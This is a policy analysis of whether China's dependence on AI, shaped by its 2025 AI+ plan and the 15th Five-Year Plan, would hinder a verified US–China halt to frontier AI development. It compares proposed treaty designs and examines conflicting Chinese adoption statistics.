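# China's Dependence on AI and the Prospects for a US–China Halt to Frontier Development

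## What a US–China halt would stop, and how dependence could block it

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building more capable ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Many researchers expect it to lead eventually to artificial superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work. Some of them think people would lose control of such systems, so several groups have proposed that the two countries stop frontier development together.

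These proposals assume that both governments will still be able to accept a halt, which may not be true for long. In both China and the United States, firms are rebuilding their work around AI, ministries are including it in their plans and armed forces are buying it. If one country comes to rely on AI much faster than the other, it might refuse a halt that the other would still accept. How likely that is depends a good deal on what the halt would stop, because a country can use AI widely and still lose little from some kinds of halt.

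### Training, running and compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text, images and practice tasks and adjust the numbers until the model's output improves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or check a photograph, is a separate activity called inference. Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Many of the best-known of these open-weight models are Chinese.

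Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations on decimal numbers, that it uses. Near-frontier models of 2025 took a few trillion trillion (10²⁴) FLOP. Only large clusters of specialised chips can do that in a reasonable time, and such clusters are hard to hide, so most plans for a halt begin with the chips.

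A halt is an agreed and verified stop to developing more capable frontier AI. Models already in use could remain in use. Two groups have worked out in some detail how a halt might work, but they would stop development at very different points.

### A ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a possible treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. In their draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries join as they come to support the treaty, partly because members keep access to AI chips and outsiders lose it.

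Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, and place those clusters under inspection at declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Smaller owners might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

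The treaty would then limit training by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model, unless the technical body makes an exception, for instance for self-driving vehicles or medical technology.
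- Models that predate the treaty may receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

The chip rule and the training rule support each other. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so an owner who stays under the inspection limit could hardly train a forbidden model. The upper limit is also strict, a little below the training compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

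Better algorithms would weaken these limits over time, since the computation developers need to reach the same ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips. Research on particular applications, including industrial automation, would stay legal.

People could keep using the models they have. Inspectors would check that chips in the declared centres were running old models and not training new ones. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ threshold, and developers had published the weights of many of them. No government could recall those weights, so the draft limits only heavy retraining. Two provisions might still affect ordinary users. Where inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off until they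 can. The Council may also cap yearly chip production at a level that covers replacement and modest growth. Scher and colleagues accept that industry and financial markets would bear costs and that the halt could last for decades.

### A rising ceiling, then a pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group offers this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario's stated aim is a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China (quoted in Axios, *First look*, 2026).

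Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, an American president proposes joint regulation in the late 2020s and China agrees, partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips through customer records and the size of the data centres; the project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. All of these chips go into data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit.

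For some years after that, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models and selling them to businesses, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The halt comes in the mid-2030s, once models match top human experts. Very large numbers of those models then work on making more capable ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, compared with 2030 in the same scenario without a deal. One reason for not waiting longer is that such agreements tend to break down, which matters a great deal when the two sides rely on AI unequally.

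Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put the project's own odds of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. The scenario also includes Plan S, a stricter option that aims for a much longer stop. In the discussion under the announcement, one of the scenario's writers said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

The date of a halt may matter more for dependence than how the halt works. Scher and colleagues would stop immediately, while AI is still new to most workplaces. Under Plan A, the ceiling stops rising only after AI has transformed the economy. Output grows by about 85 per cent around 2032–33, AI can do most white-collar jobs, and Americans live partly on a yearly dividend of $25,000 a head in 2033 and, after adjusting for falling prices, $1.6 million by 2035. These figures come from a scenario and warrant caution. But a government that kept the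 halt in 2036 would be holding back the technology that paid its citizens' incomes. Plan A can survive that only because the existing models keep running and producing income, and because both countries accepted the ceiling before they had that income.

### Why the window might close

The window for a halt is the period in which both governments would still accept one and keep to it. The argument that this window shrinks as reliance on AI grows has three steps.

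The longer a company uses AI, the harder it becomes to stop. A company that is only trying AI out can drop it next month, but one that has used it for three years may have let go of the staff who used to do the work, stopped maintaining its older software and promised customers prices it can meet only with AI. Many companies also make plans that assume next year's model will do what this year's cannot.

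The people who gain from AI development organise to defend it. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and local officials with a data centre in their district know what a halt would cost them, while the benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, is spread over everybody and is hard to see. A campaign for a pause can also strengthen its opponents. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that it could backfire if leading AI firms unite in defence, play down the risks and marginalise safety researchers.

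Finally, governments build plans on AI. Once a finance ministry counts on AI for growth, or a defence ministry designs its forces around it, a halt would require leaders to abandon their own policies. China's AI+ plan, the State Council's August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy, society and government, is such a commitment. Official backing then increases adoption, which makes stopping even harder.

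Scher and colleagues add a technical reason not to wait, which compounds the economic one. Their draft can leave existing models alone because those models are not yet dangerous to run. If developers first train a model that could cause a catastrophe in use, or that could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. An early halt could therefore spare nearly everything that firms and ministries already do with AI, while a late one might have to interfere with it. Reliance on existing models would hardly hinder a halt today, but it would then become a real obstacle.

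*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) applies the economic argument to timing, disputing the view that the world should pause only once AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people. Katja Grace's essay *AI pause the case for ASAP*, on which Dickens builds, gives three reasons people hold that view: a later pause would leave better AI available for safety research, an unnecessary pause would use up political credit, and present models are not yet dangerous. Dickens answers that human-level AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would press hard against any stop. He adds that AI able to speed up safety work could also speed up capabilities work, probably by more, and could let one person in a garage do what once took a team, making secret research harder to catch. It also seems unwise to him to let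 a technology transform society first and trust that a plan made before the change will still work.

He acknowledges that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts to take people's jobs, anger might create more will to pause than profit creates resistance. He hopes so, but would not count on it. His post offers no data, and reasoning alone cannot settle which force would be stronger. The balance could also shift at different times in the two countries. A reader, Charlie Guthmann, raised the question of how an IPO would affect the difficulty of a pause. A stock-market listing by an AI company would presumably add pension funds and small savers to the people who lose from a pause.

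Bostrom, unlike Dickens, favours a late pause. He argues that a month of delay adds far more safety late than early, because researchers can then study and test the actual system. He would move quickly towards human-level AI and be ready to slow down there for months or a small number of years. He also warns that a pause might cause a recession. Bostrom mostly addresses how useful a pause would be, while Dickens mostly addresses whether one could be achieved. Both could be right, in which case the most useful pause is also the hardest to achieve. Bostrom also describes a smaller pause for two closely matched countries, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirm that the largest data centres are idle. A government might accept that at a level of dependence on AI where it would refuse an open-ended halt.

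### How dependent is dependent?

One objection is that both economies prospered without AI. China was the world's second-largest economy, and the United States the richest large country, long before chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022. Firms that did without these tools four years ago could presumably do without better ones next year, and under a halt they would keep the models they already have. According to Rodriguez and Cox, even if AI froze at today's level, society would still go through a change on the scale of the internet over the following 20 years.

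I think this reply describes the present accurately, and it refutes the idea that a halt now would wreck either economy. It is weaker as a forecast, because managing without a technology in the past doesn't show that people could give it up after reorganising around it. Cities, for example, prospered before electricity but could not give it up now. The reply also concerns whole economies, while resistance to a halt would come from particular firms, regions and ministries that had staked a great deal on AI.

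Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several conditions. Three kinds of dependence need separate treatment:

- **Dependence on AI in use** is what would break or cost more if AI systems already deployed were withdrawn. A hospital that reads scans with AI and no longer employs enough radiologists has it.
- **Dependence on AI progress** covers the investment, growth plans and jobs that rest on future, better AI. A company that has borrowed to build data centres for models that do not yet exist has it, even if it uses hardly any AI itself.
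- **Security dependence** covers military, policing and intelligence plans that rest on present or future AI.

Suppose a factory uses an open-weight model to read maintenance logs and sort photographs of faulty parts, running it on a server as powerful as eight H100s. The server is below the 16-H100 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, so the factory can keep it without inspectors. Nobody can recall the weights. The factory may even retrain the model on its own photographs without permission, using up to 10²² FLOP, which would keep its chips busy for about two weeks. The day after the halt begins, it makes the same parts at the same cost. It loses the better model it would have downloaded next year and any savings its managers expected from it.

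A factory can depend heavily on the AI it already uses and still have almost no reason to oppose a halt to development. The same is largely true of a country full of such factories, even if its adoption rate is high. Companies that build data centres do have a reason to oppose a halt.

The separation is imperfect for two reasons. First, many firms rent access to a model over the internet and don't hold its weights. If their supplier's lenders expected it to keep releasing better models, it may fail when a halt prevents that, and its customers would lose a service that the treaty allowed. Firms with their own copies are safer. Second, a model that nobody improves slowly goes out of date as new products, regulations and software appear that weren't in its training data, and light retraining may only partly make up for this.

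Security dependence is different because an army that stops improving its AI loses little if the rival army has stopped too, but possibly a great deal if it has not. Scher and colleagues allow lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, though the other side would still need enough evidence that no dangerous work was happening there. Generals would more easily accept a full exemption for national security, but Bostrom points out that it would shift AI work from civilians to the military.

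### The cost on the first day and the cost after three years

How long a loss lasts matters as well as how large it is. *Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the American international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does to a country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. In the book's example, two countries that each import 35 per cent of their petroleum are equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic wells at moderate expense and the other has no wells, the second is far more vulnerable.

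A halt to frontier development could hurt share prices and construction within days, and a country whose recent growth depends on building data centres would be very sensitive to it. Over the next few years, capital and engineers could move into other work, much of it adapting existing models to particular industries, and the lasting economic damage might be small. A country with modest AI investment could be little affected at first, but later have no substitute for the better AI it had expected when planning for an ageing workforce.

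A country that loses an oil supplier normally looks for another, but a halt is designed to leave no other supplier of more capable models. A country under a halt has to rely on older models, narrower tools or people. Its rival faces the same limit, which makes the loss easier to bear politically than a one-sided embargo.

Leaders tend to feel sensitivity first, through falling markets and angry companies, and it may decide whether they sign. Vulnerability matters more to whether they still comply years later. Most public statistics on AI, in China and elsewhere, count the people or firms that use it. These counts are evidence about dependence on AI already in use, which a halt to development would disrupt least, and they don't distinguish firms that could easily do without AI from firms that would have to close.

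## The 2025 AI+ plan and how Beijing carries it out

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the AI+ plan on 26 August 2025. The name means AI plus a sector, as in AI plus energy. Ministries, cities and state companies have since issued their own versions, and the 15th Five-Year Plan extends the programme to 2030. How much the programme would hinder a halt depends on whether it needs better models than today's and on how many people's budgets and careers rely on it.

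### Six fields and three deadlines

The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) cover science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In China, an opinion of this kind instructs lower levels of government, but it isn't a law and carries no budget. For each field, ministers list uses of AI they would like to see, such as factory design, testing and production, smarter farm machinery, virtual teachers, and help with medical diagnosis. Global cooperation mostly means offering open-source AI to poorer countries and backing the United Nations as the main forum for AI rules.

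The State Council attached three dates:

- By 2027, AI should be broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields, and the penetration rate of "new generation" smart terminals and intelligent agents should exceed 70 per cent. Terminals are devices such as AI phones, connected cars and robots. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own.
- By 2030, that rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
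- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and intelligent society.

Few people seem to know what the percentages measure. The Chinese text (State Council, 2025) sets the target for "applications such as" terminals and agents, so other products could count too. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan reports asking a number of people, some of them Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the rate refers to the six fields or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most added that the text was unclear. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, considers the targets nearly impossible to hit. He also sees them as more of a gesture than a commitment, since nobody can measure them.

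The second half of the document deals with supply. The State Council wants better models, data, compute, open-source software and training for workers, and it tells officials to use public funding and procurement to help. It specifically asks for very large computing clusters, breakthroughs in AI chips and research into more efficient ways to train models.

The document never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a person can do. *The AI Plus initiative*, an analysis by Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, explains the plan mainly by the country's ageing population. About 22 per cent of Chinese people are over 60, and forecasters expect 32.5 per cent by 2035, yet the leadership wants economic growth to average at least 4.5 per cent until then. With fewer workers, that growth has to come from higher productivity. Sheehan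 also reads the plan as a drive to use roughly today's AI. He can't rule out that the public focus on applications hides a separate AGI effort, but he thinks Beijing's priorities can fairly be judged by where it sends its scarce money, chips and talent.

### How the plan reaches a steelworks

Sheehan calls the usual method "call and response". The leadership announces a broad priority, and officials, companies, universities and investors respond with projects, because those who visibly advance the priority can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. After the State Council's 2017 AI plan, for example, one Beijing police branch spent 2.75 million yuan on person-tracking software, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. Many such projects waste money, but the campaign as a whole can still be worthwhile if the technology is useful enough.

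The ministries responded quickly this time. Within weeks, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC, the planning commission that drafted and coordinates AI+, issued a plan for the energy industry up to 2030. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, the plan's uses for AI include predicting equipment failures, balancing renewable power and taking over dangerous jobs in coal mines and on offshore rigs. In January 2026 the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies published the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), with appendices for individual industries. The education ministry posted its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) in April and, in the opening lines of CSET's translation, cites the State Council's requirements as a reason for writing it. A software plan followed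 on 11 September, Zhang (2026) reported in *软件产业迎利好* from the ministry's press conference.

Local governments copy the national plan and often set more ambitious targets. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the AI+ action plan of a very large city in the south-west, repeats the national wording on penetration but sets the 70 per cent goal a year earlier, for 2026. The city divides the work into 15 tasks and names the bureaus responsible for each, and an executive vice-mayor chairs the coordinating group. In July 2026 the city added a longer-term programme, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), with a table that lists 2030 goals alongside 2025 baselines.

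| Plan | Issued | Goals that officials can count |
|---|---|---|
| National, State Council | August 2025 | Penetration over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030 |
| Manufacturing, MIIT and seven other agencies | January 2026 | By 2027: 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses, 100 datasets, 1,000 benchmark firms |
| Software, MIIT, reported by Zhang | September 2026 | By 2028: AI coding tools and platforms in 20,000 larger firms, 100 upgrade projects, 100 benchmark agent applications |
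| Chongqing, Chongqing Municipal Government | December 2025 | Penetration over 70 per cent by 2026 and over 80 per cent by 2027 |
| Chongqing, Chongqing Municipal Government | July 2026 | By 2030: penetration over 90 per cent, core industries of the intelligent economy above 250 billion yuan |

The ministries replaced the vague percentage with things they can count. Targets for the number of agents or benchmark firms are easy to meet because the ministry decides what qualifies, and none of the goals requires a factory to produce more or a software firm to cut its costs.

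Much of the practical work goes through pilot bases, which are shared test sites where developers try out AI tools under working conditions before factories buy them. Successful results can become industry standards. China had more than 30 national pilot bases by December 2026, according to *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua. At one in Jinan, the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is adding AI to software for design, production control and business management, and plans 20 demonstration uses for other firms to copy.

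Companies owned by the central government have less choice about taking part. Their supervisor, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, has published about 100 benchmark uses in 20 industries, as an official explained in Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation* (2026). One of them is an AI controller at the steelmaker China Baowu that runs a furnace from mixing materials to removing slag. It brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, a small sum for the world's largest steel company.

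Subsidies lower the price of AI for everyone else. MIIT encourages local governments to give firms vouchers for compute or access to models. Shanghai may take the more unusual step of letting firms count what they pay for tokens, the units of text by which suppliers bill for AI models, as a technical upgrade that qualifies for support, according to etnet's *上海：力爭到2030年軟件和信息服務業產業規模達4萬億元*, a report on the city's software plan. Equipment subsidies usually end once the firm has bought the equipment, but a firm that gets help with its monthly AI bill must pay the full bill itself or use less AI when the help stops.

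Performance reviews matter at least as much as money. Chongqing now counts a state company's AI spending as profit when it assesses the company's results, provided the spending qualifies as research. Managers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such spending, since it lowers the profit their superiors judge them on. The city is also exploring whether academics' open-source contributions could count towards promotion.

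### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the national legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets government priorities for 2026 to 2030. Its outline provides for "full implementation" of AI+, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). This gives the programme stronger backing than the 2025 document alone, because provinces, cities and ministries draw up matching five-year plans, such as Chongqing's July programme.

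The planners also set a target for the digital economy to reach 12.5 per cent of GDP by 2030, according to the consultancy newsletter Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026). The Chinese text, published by Hubei Daily as *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026), puts the share of core digital industries at just over 10.5 per cent at the end of the previous plan. The target is therefore a rise of about two percentage points in five years, and AI is only one part of a category that also includes telecoms, electronics and ordinary software.

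The Five-Year Plan mentions AGI, which may matter for a halt. It is the first consequential national policy document to do so, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). A mention in a 62-chapter outline doesn't amount to a national AGI project, and Trivium had warned the year before that Chinese technology officials tend to pick up whatever the rest of the world is excited about, as they did with the metaverse. But the mention weakens the argument, common in 2025, that Beijing's silence on AGI showed a lack of interest.

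The priorities officials describe publicly have stayed practical. At a press conference in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC named mining, work at heights and disaster response as the first uses to support in the new plan period, with further pilot bases in manufacturing, energy, transport and healthcare.

### Can the plan work?

Within a week of the plan's release, Scott Singer, another Carnegie researcher, argued in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) that it would fail. He compares it with Internet+, the 2015 campaign on which Beijing modelled AI+. In his account, the government signalled what it wanted from Internet+, local governments and private investors supplied the money, and many ventures failed but enough succeeded. This worked because venture capital was plentiful and the technology was ready. Mobile payment and food delivery companies needed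 cash to sign up customers and build delivery networks, but their apps already worked. AI often isn't reliable in a particular setting until engineers have adapted it, and a hospital may need months or years to fit a model to its procedures, regulations and existing systems. Singer doubted that investors would wait that long when venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had just fallen by nearly half in a year.

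Sheehan reached a similar view for slightly different reasons. Local officials need money to respond to Beijing's call, but they lost much of their income from land sales when the housing boom ended. After years of erratic regulation, many private investors were reluctant to follow the government into another new technology. State companies are the easiest for Beijing to mobilise, but he has a low opinion of their technical skill. Trivium cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5 per cent of executives at state firms felt that their digital upgrades were meeting expectations.

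He also made the best case for the other side, and readers most often take from it the idea of "policy as permission". An official who tries something new risks punishment if it fails. A State Council document that praises experiments and asks for tolerance of failed trials reduces that risk, even if it brings no funding. Some useful steps also cost almost nothing. Public bodies can release datasets, and judges can respond to the document by ruling more generously on the use of copyrighted text to train models. Richer places such as Shenzhen and Shanghai could pay for the early trials, and private firms would copy what worked. Sheehan nonetheless leaned towards the pessimists. He expects such documents to have most of their effect in about two years, and he wrote that if China did spread AI widely within a decade, the credit would belong to economic recovery, cheaper technology and stubborn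 entrepreneurs.

More than fifteen months of those two years have passed, and the record supports each side on different points. Officials have certainly used the permission. They have issued many more plans and lists of approved uses, set up many more bases, and gone ahead with the cheap measures on data. State companies alone have pooled more than 1,000 datasets for energy, transport, low-carbon development and finance.

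The funding is harder to trace. The published version of Chongqing's 2025 plan is abridged and names no sum, but it commits the city to seeking national funds and encourages private investment. In December 2026 an MIIT official promised to use the state's AI fund to bring in more private capital, according to Milliyet's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The promise fits the doubts about investors better than a rush of private money, but it is weak evidence because governments make such promises in good years too.

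The doubts about integration have held up best, and people inside the Chinese government share them. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, who said the main obstacles in manufacturing were strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production settings and cost, rather than the limits of large AI models. When MIIT presented the software plan, ministry official Wang Weiwei said AI was still not integrated deeply or broadly enough into the software industry. If he is right, integration is probably even weaker in chemicals or mining, because AI tools are strongest in software.

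Official adoption figures don't settle the matter. They range from just over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers to more than 80 per cent in "key industries", too far apart to be measuring the same thing.

The 2025 document had one sentence about risks to employment. In the autumn of 2026 the State Council's General Office issued 18 points on the subject, summarised in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (Rai, 2026). Under these, authorities should be cautious about the scale and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries and assess how some large projects would affect jobs. Companies should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers and help them retrain. These are mostly encouragements, and local officials who have promised 80 per cent penetration may ignore them. Still, the leadership qualified its own campaign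 about a year after launching it, once it saw a danger to jobs.

### What became of the earlier campaigns

Start-ups multiplied after both Internet+ and the 2017 AI plan. Sheehan, who watched both campaigns up close and talked to entrepreneurs and investors at the time, believes they made a real difference, though he admits that officials sometimes claim credit for what was happening anyway. According to Singer, China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. But the State Council issued its AI plan only in July 2017, when much of that money must already have been on its way.

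In 2017 the State Council set a goal for China's core AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030. According to official figures, it exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, five years early, though officials may not have counted the same companies in 2017 and 2025. The plan succeeded by this measure, but the industry's size shows almost nothing about how much factories, hospitals or ministries had come to need AI. The industry could have grown that large by selling chips and cameras to customers who would have managed without them.

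Between 2020 and 2022 Beijing cracked down on the large internet companies that its Internet+ campaign had helped to build. Investors lost heavily, and according to Sheehan many still don't trust the government. By then a large part of the population used those companies' apps to pay, travel and order meals, and kept using them throughout. A halt to frontier development would similarly damage the prospects of AI companies while leaving their existing services in place. But Beijing acted alone in 2020 and could change course whenever it liked, as it did from 2023, whereas under a treaty it would need Washington's consent.

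### What the targets show, and whom a halt would hurt

A target is good evidence of intent, and it also gives people a stake in meeting it. In China, those people include the bureaus on Chongqing's task list, the managers whose AI spending now counts as profit, the operators of the pilot bases, and the NDRC itself, all of whom would want to avoid having to explain a missed goal.

But meeting an adoption target is weak evidence of reliance on AI. A household that replaces its phone may raise the penetration rate without ever opening the AI assistant. A state firm can install a model to satisfy its supervisor and keep working as before. After the rush to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, one newsletter, quoted by Sheehan, found the results "shallow, narrow, and slow". In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute for research on China, suggests output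 per worker in each industry as a better measure than the number of robots firms have installed.

Even the officials with a stake in AI+ would not all lose from a halt, because the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted leaves existing models in use. If Yang is right that data, reliability and cost are holding manufacturing back, the pilot bases could have years of work to do without a better general-purpose model. Chongqing could meet its 80 per cent target during a halt.

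A halt would conflict with the second half of the State Council's document, which calls for more efficient training, better AI chips and very large clusters. The draft treaty would ban or restrict all three. The losers would be chip designers, the telecom operators that build clusters for the state, and the officials who sponsor them. They are fewer than the factories using AI, but Yang also said that AI's short-term contribution to growth will depend on investment in computing infrastructure. If so, a halt would do the most damage to the part of AI+ that currently adds most to China's growth figures.

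## Measuring how far Chinese firms and households rely on AI

At the start of December 2026, two Chinese government agencies gave different figures for AI use in industry. The NDRC put the penetration rate in "key industries" above 80 per cent, Xinhua reported. MIIT put adoption among above-designated-size manufacturers above 30 per cent, according to Global Times (2026). The AI+ plan aims for 70 per cent by 2027. The NDRC's figure would mean industry has already passed that target, while MIIT's would put it about halfway there.

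Officials had already announced both figures at a press conference in Shanghai on 7 July. Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC gave the 80 per cent figure, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026), and Gan Xiaobin of MIIT gave the 30 per cent figure, according to Jiemian's *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (2026).

### Different groups and different rules

MIIT's group includes only manufacturers above designated size, meaning those with revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) a year. This leaves out small workshops, which probably use less AI. The NDRC's group is less clear because Wang did not name the key industries, which could include steel, banking or telecoms. Officials may also have picked them partly because AI was already spreading there.

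Journalists further blur which firms are being counted. Jiemian gave MIIT's AI adoption rate for industrial firms, which include mines and power companies as well as factories. Two weeks later, MIIT's chief engineer repeated the figure for manufacturers, according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). In English, Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) applied the same rate to the country's "major large and medium-sized enterprises", which readers could easily take to include supermarkets and hotels.

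It is also unclear what counts as use, since neither official gave a definition. A manufacturer with one camera that spots scratched parts may count the same as one whose AI schedules the whole plant. Global Times' *China's high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation* illustrates the 80 per cent figure with China's smart factories and a Guizhou company that makes dental prostheses. Dentists used to wait at least a week for a prosthesis and can now have one the same afternoon, but most of that improvement probably comes from digital scanning and 3D printing rather than AI. If officials count such cases, the 80 per cent reflects modern equipment as much as AI.

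The firms and ministries that report these figures also have an interest in meeting the plan's targets, so none of them benefits from a strict definition of AI use.

Accurate measures of AI use can differ widely depending on whether they count industries, firms or tasks. Suppose an economy has ten industries with ten firms each. In eight of the industries, four firms use AI, each for one of its ten main tasks. AI is then used in 80 per cent of industries, by 32 per cent of firms and for about 3 per cent of the firms' main tasks.

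Chinese researchers count uses as well as firms. In the first half of 2026, manufacturers used AI in 34.2 per cent of "priority scenarios", the kinds of use officials most want to see, such as quality inspection. This was up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Exame's *Um terço das áreas prioritárias da indústria chinesa já adota inteligência artificial* (2026), a Brazilian article on a report released at a manufacturing conference in Hefei. Only 10.6 per cent of large manufacturers used large AI models in their operations. This is probably the most useful industrial figure for judging the effects of a halt, because large models are the kind of AI that would stop getting more capable. If the researchers and MIIT surveyed roughly the same firms, about two-thirds of the manufacturers that MIIT counts as users have only older or narrower AI, such as image recognition on a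 production line.

IDC, a market research company, put the penetration of AI and agents among Chinese industrial firms much higher, at 47.5 per cent in 2025, up from 9.6 per cent in 2024, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). Factories rarely change that fast, so a looser definition may explain more of the jump than new installations do. The NDRC was also already quoting the 2025 figure in August 2025, so the figure cannot cover the whole year.

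MIIT's figure, by contrast, has hardly changed. In March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, put it at "over 30 per cent" as of the end of 2025, according to China Review News's *工信部：人工智能與製造要"雙向奔赴"* (2026). His officials used the same words in July and December. Adoption may have stalled for a year, but the ministry has more likely been repeating an old result, given the rise in priority scenarios over a similar period.

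Two planned standards may clear up some of this confusion. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT, is leading work on them, according to *Индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърля 1,2 трлн. юана* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, which is not a strong source. The standards would define the AI sector and identify its companies, giving official statistics a common basis. They would show which firms sell AI but would not help much in measuring which firms use it.

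### Seventy per cent of what?

The specialists Sheehan asked disagreed on what the plan's own goal counts, and published accounts differ too. Geopolitechs, a newsletter that translated the plan, takes the goal to mean that AI products will become daily necessities for over 70 per cent of people in China. The Russian state agency TASS also treats it as a share of the population in *China to integrate AI into economy, society by 2027*. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, by Singapore-based researchers Kong and Li (2026), describes it as the penetration of AI-native devices and agents, which sounds more like a share of products. The wording on "applications" is loose enough that an official could also read the goal as the share of workplaces or tasks that use AI.

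The closest statistic for the population's reliance on AI is the share of people who use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. That share passed 50 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026). For products, an NDRC official expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, according to a report on the July press conference in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026).

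| What the percentage could count | Latest value | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Key industries (NDRC) | Over 80 per cent, December 2026 | Xinhua |
| New phones and computers with AI | Over half of sales expected in 2026 | 24 Chasa |
| People who use generative AI | Over 50 per cent, mid-2026 | Wang |
| Industrial firms (IDC) | 47.5 per cent, 2025 | China Innovation Watch |
| Priority uses in manufacturing | 34.2 per cent, first half of 2026 | Exame |
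| Above-designated-size manufacturers (MIIT) | Over 30 per cent, December 2026 | Global Times |
| Large manufacturers with large models | 10.6 per cent, first half of 2026 | Exame |

An official could cite the top row to declare success for 2027 today, or a row near the bottom to argue for a bigger budget.

### Users and tokens

The user figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that publishes the standard statistics on Chinese internet use. It counted 602 million generative-AI users in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, according to *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025* (Zhang, 2026). That was 353 million more than a year earlier. By mid-2026 the total had passed 700 million, so growth had slowed to roughly 100 million in half a year. At that pace, about 70 per cent of the population would be using generative AI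 at the end of 2027, which would just meet the target if it is read as a share of the population.

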